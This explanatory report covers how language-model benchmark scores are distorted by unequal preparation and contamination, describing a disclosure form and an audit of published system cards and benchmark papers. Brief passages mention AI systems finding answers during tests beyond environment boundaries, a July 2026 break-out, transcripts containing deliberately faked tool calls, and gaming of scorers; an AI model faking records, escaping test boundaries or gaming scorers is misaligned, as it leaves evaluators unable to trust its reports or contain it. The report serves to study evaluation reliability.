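Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that benchmarks meant to measure similar skills often rank models differently, and that giving every model the same preparation makes the rankings more consistent. We would expect this if unequal practice had distorted the original rankings. But consistency alone doesn't show that the new rankings are right, since two benchmarks could share the same fault.

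The choice of training data can also affect the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), Wang and Heckel fine-tuned copies of one small mathematics model, each on 1,000 examples from a different collection. The copies' accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

They therefore developed a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then attempts each benchmark question several times, and training rewards it for giving its most frequent answer, without using the known answers. On MATH-500, changing the example changed the results by less than one point.

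Wang and Heckel used this method to compare the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve their reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Once all the models had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel concluded that much of the reported improvement had come from familiarity with the task. Models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

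This is good evidence that a lack of practice can make a model look worse than it is, but weaker evidence about memorised answers. If a model has already memorised the correct answer to an item, it may give that answer most often, and the preparation will reinforce it. MATH-500 is public, so the original model could also have seen it, and practice might then help the model retrieve those answers. Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half to check whether their method merely fitted models to the practice questions. Accuracy was similar on both halves, but an earlier leak could have raised both scores.

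The bigger obstacle is that outsiders can't retrain most leading commercial models. Where a company offers fine-tuning as a service, it controls how the training works. The company could run the preparation itself, but readers would have to trust it to treat its own and its competitors' models equally.

Most buyers need to know how a model performs as sold, without extra training, and tests that give every model equal preparation don't measure this. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that ordinary testing remains useful for this purpose. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough for the job.

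### A form for disclosing what is known

Since outsiders can rarely rule out contamination, Angulo and colleagues want every published score to come with a short form. It has four fields:

- **Test strata:** the score for each important group of items, with the number of items and a confidence interval. An average can hide poor results on a small group, such as rare diseases.
- **Elicitation budget:** the effort that went into getting good answers from the model. This includes the harness and its version, the limit on computing or tokens, the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose between them.
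- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five kinds of contamination. The evaluator marks each one "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether other people can produce fresh items with the same procedure.

The elicitation field matters because the same model can get very different scores in different conditions, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3.

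Suppose the 70% score in the earlier example came from LeaseFiles, an invented benchmark in which an agent answers 200 private questions about a folder of leases. The evaluator could fill in the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test strata | One lease: 80% of 120 questions (95% interval 73% to 87%). Several leases: 55% of 80 questions (44% to 66%). The designer chose these groups before scoring |
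| Elicitation budget | LeaseRunner harness, version 1.4; up to 50,000 tokens per question; one attempt, whose answer counts |
| The item itself | Controlled: the questions have never been online, and the model ran on the evaluator's own computers |
| The item's source material | Not controlled: some of the leases come from public court records |
| The outcome | Not applicable: no answer depends on a later event |
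| The pattern | Unknown, not assessed: nobody tested versions with new names and dates |
| The answer, during the test | Unknown, not assessed: the network was off and staff read the transcripts, but nobody monitored the boundary of the test environment |
| Regeneration | No generator available; do not compare scores from after December 2027 |

"Unknown" is a valid answer because an outside evaluator can't inspect a closed model's training data. The evaluator should still say whether nobody outside the company could find out, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. In the LeaseFiles example, "not assessed" means that the evaluator could have tested changed versions of the items but didn't.

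Angulo and colleagues don't allow an evaluator to mark answers found during the test as controlled unless the boundary was monitored, even though the network was off and people read the transcripts. Reading transcripts may not be enough, because they can contain faked records. After the July 2026 break-out, independent investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately faked tool calls.

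Angulo and colleagues' own example shows how easy this is to get wrong. They filled in the form for a clinical genomics benchmark and marked this kind as controlled without any boundary monitoring. Their checking software flags the entry, which should be "unknown" under their rules.

Evaluators fill in the form themselves, and readers can't verify most of the entries. The form also doesn't cover gaming of the scorer, so a score could have good entries in every field and still come from tests that accept wrong answers. The form mainly helps readers see when an evaluator hasn't made a particular claim. This depends on evaluators answering honestly, and they have little incentive to write "not controlled" if competitors omit the form.

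### What published documents disclose

To find out how much of this information is already public, Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents: 12 system cards (reports that developers publish about their models), 20 papers introducing benchmarks and nine reports by outside evaluators. Two people who hadn't helped to design the scheme looked at the first capability score in each document and judged whether the text fully reported, partly reported or omitted each piece of information. The final disclosure figures cover 38 of the 41 documents.

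| Information | Documents that fully reported it |
|---|---|
| Scores for separate groups of items | 39% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% |
| Whether others can regenerate the items | 11% |
| Controls on leaked items | 5% |
| Controls on answers found during the test | 5% of the 21 documents to which this applied |

Five documents (13%) gave enough detail about the elicitation budget to meet the standard. Another 79% gave some detail, but not enough. No document addressed all five kinds of contamination.

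Benchmark papers generally disclosed the most. None of the system cards fully reported any of the items the audit looked for, although the researchers had expected them to report elicitation budgets more often than benchmark papers do. The format may be partly responsible, since a system card can cover dozens of evaluations and leave little room for each. The audit also looked at only one score per document, so a developer might have given fuller details for another score.

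The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the 29 documents used for this comparison, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight kinds of information, with a median of 0.21.

Some of these values make the agreement look worse than it was. For controls on source material, the coders gave the same answer 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because almost every answer was "omitted". When one answer is that common, chance alone produces a lot of agreement.

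Other disagreements were real, such as those over the elicitation budget, where the coders agreed in only 48% of documents, partly because one was more willing to accept a vague description of the harness. They agreed in 55% of documents on controls against finding answers during the test. After a clarification, 18 disputes about these controls remained, and ten of them were about whether the question applied to the evaluation at all.

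One of the researchers settled the disputes, so the disclosure rates depend partly on that person's judgement. The 13% is a rough estimate, but there is little doubt that complete reporting was rare, even allowing for the coders' disagreements. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced some of the vague instructions with explicit rules, such as one requiring boundary monitoring, but nobody has tested whether people apply the new rules more consistently. Evaluators may find the form easier to use than the coders did, because they know which harness they ran, while the coders had to infer it from a document.
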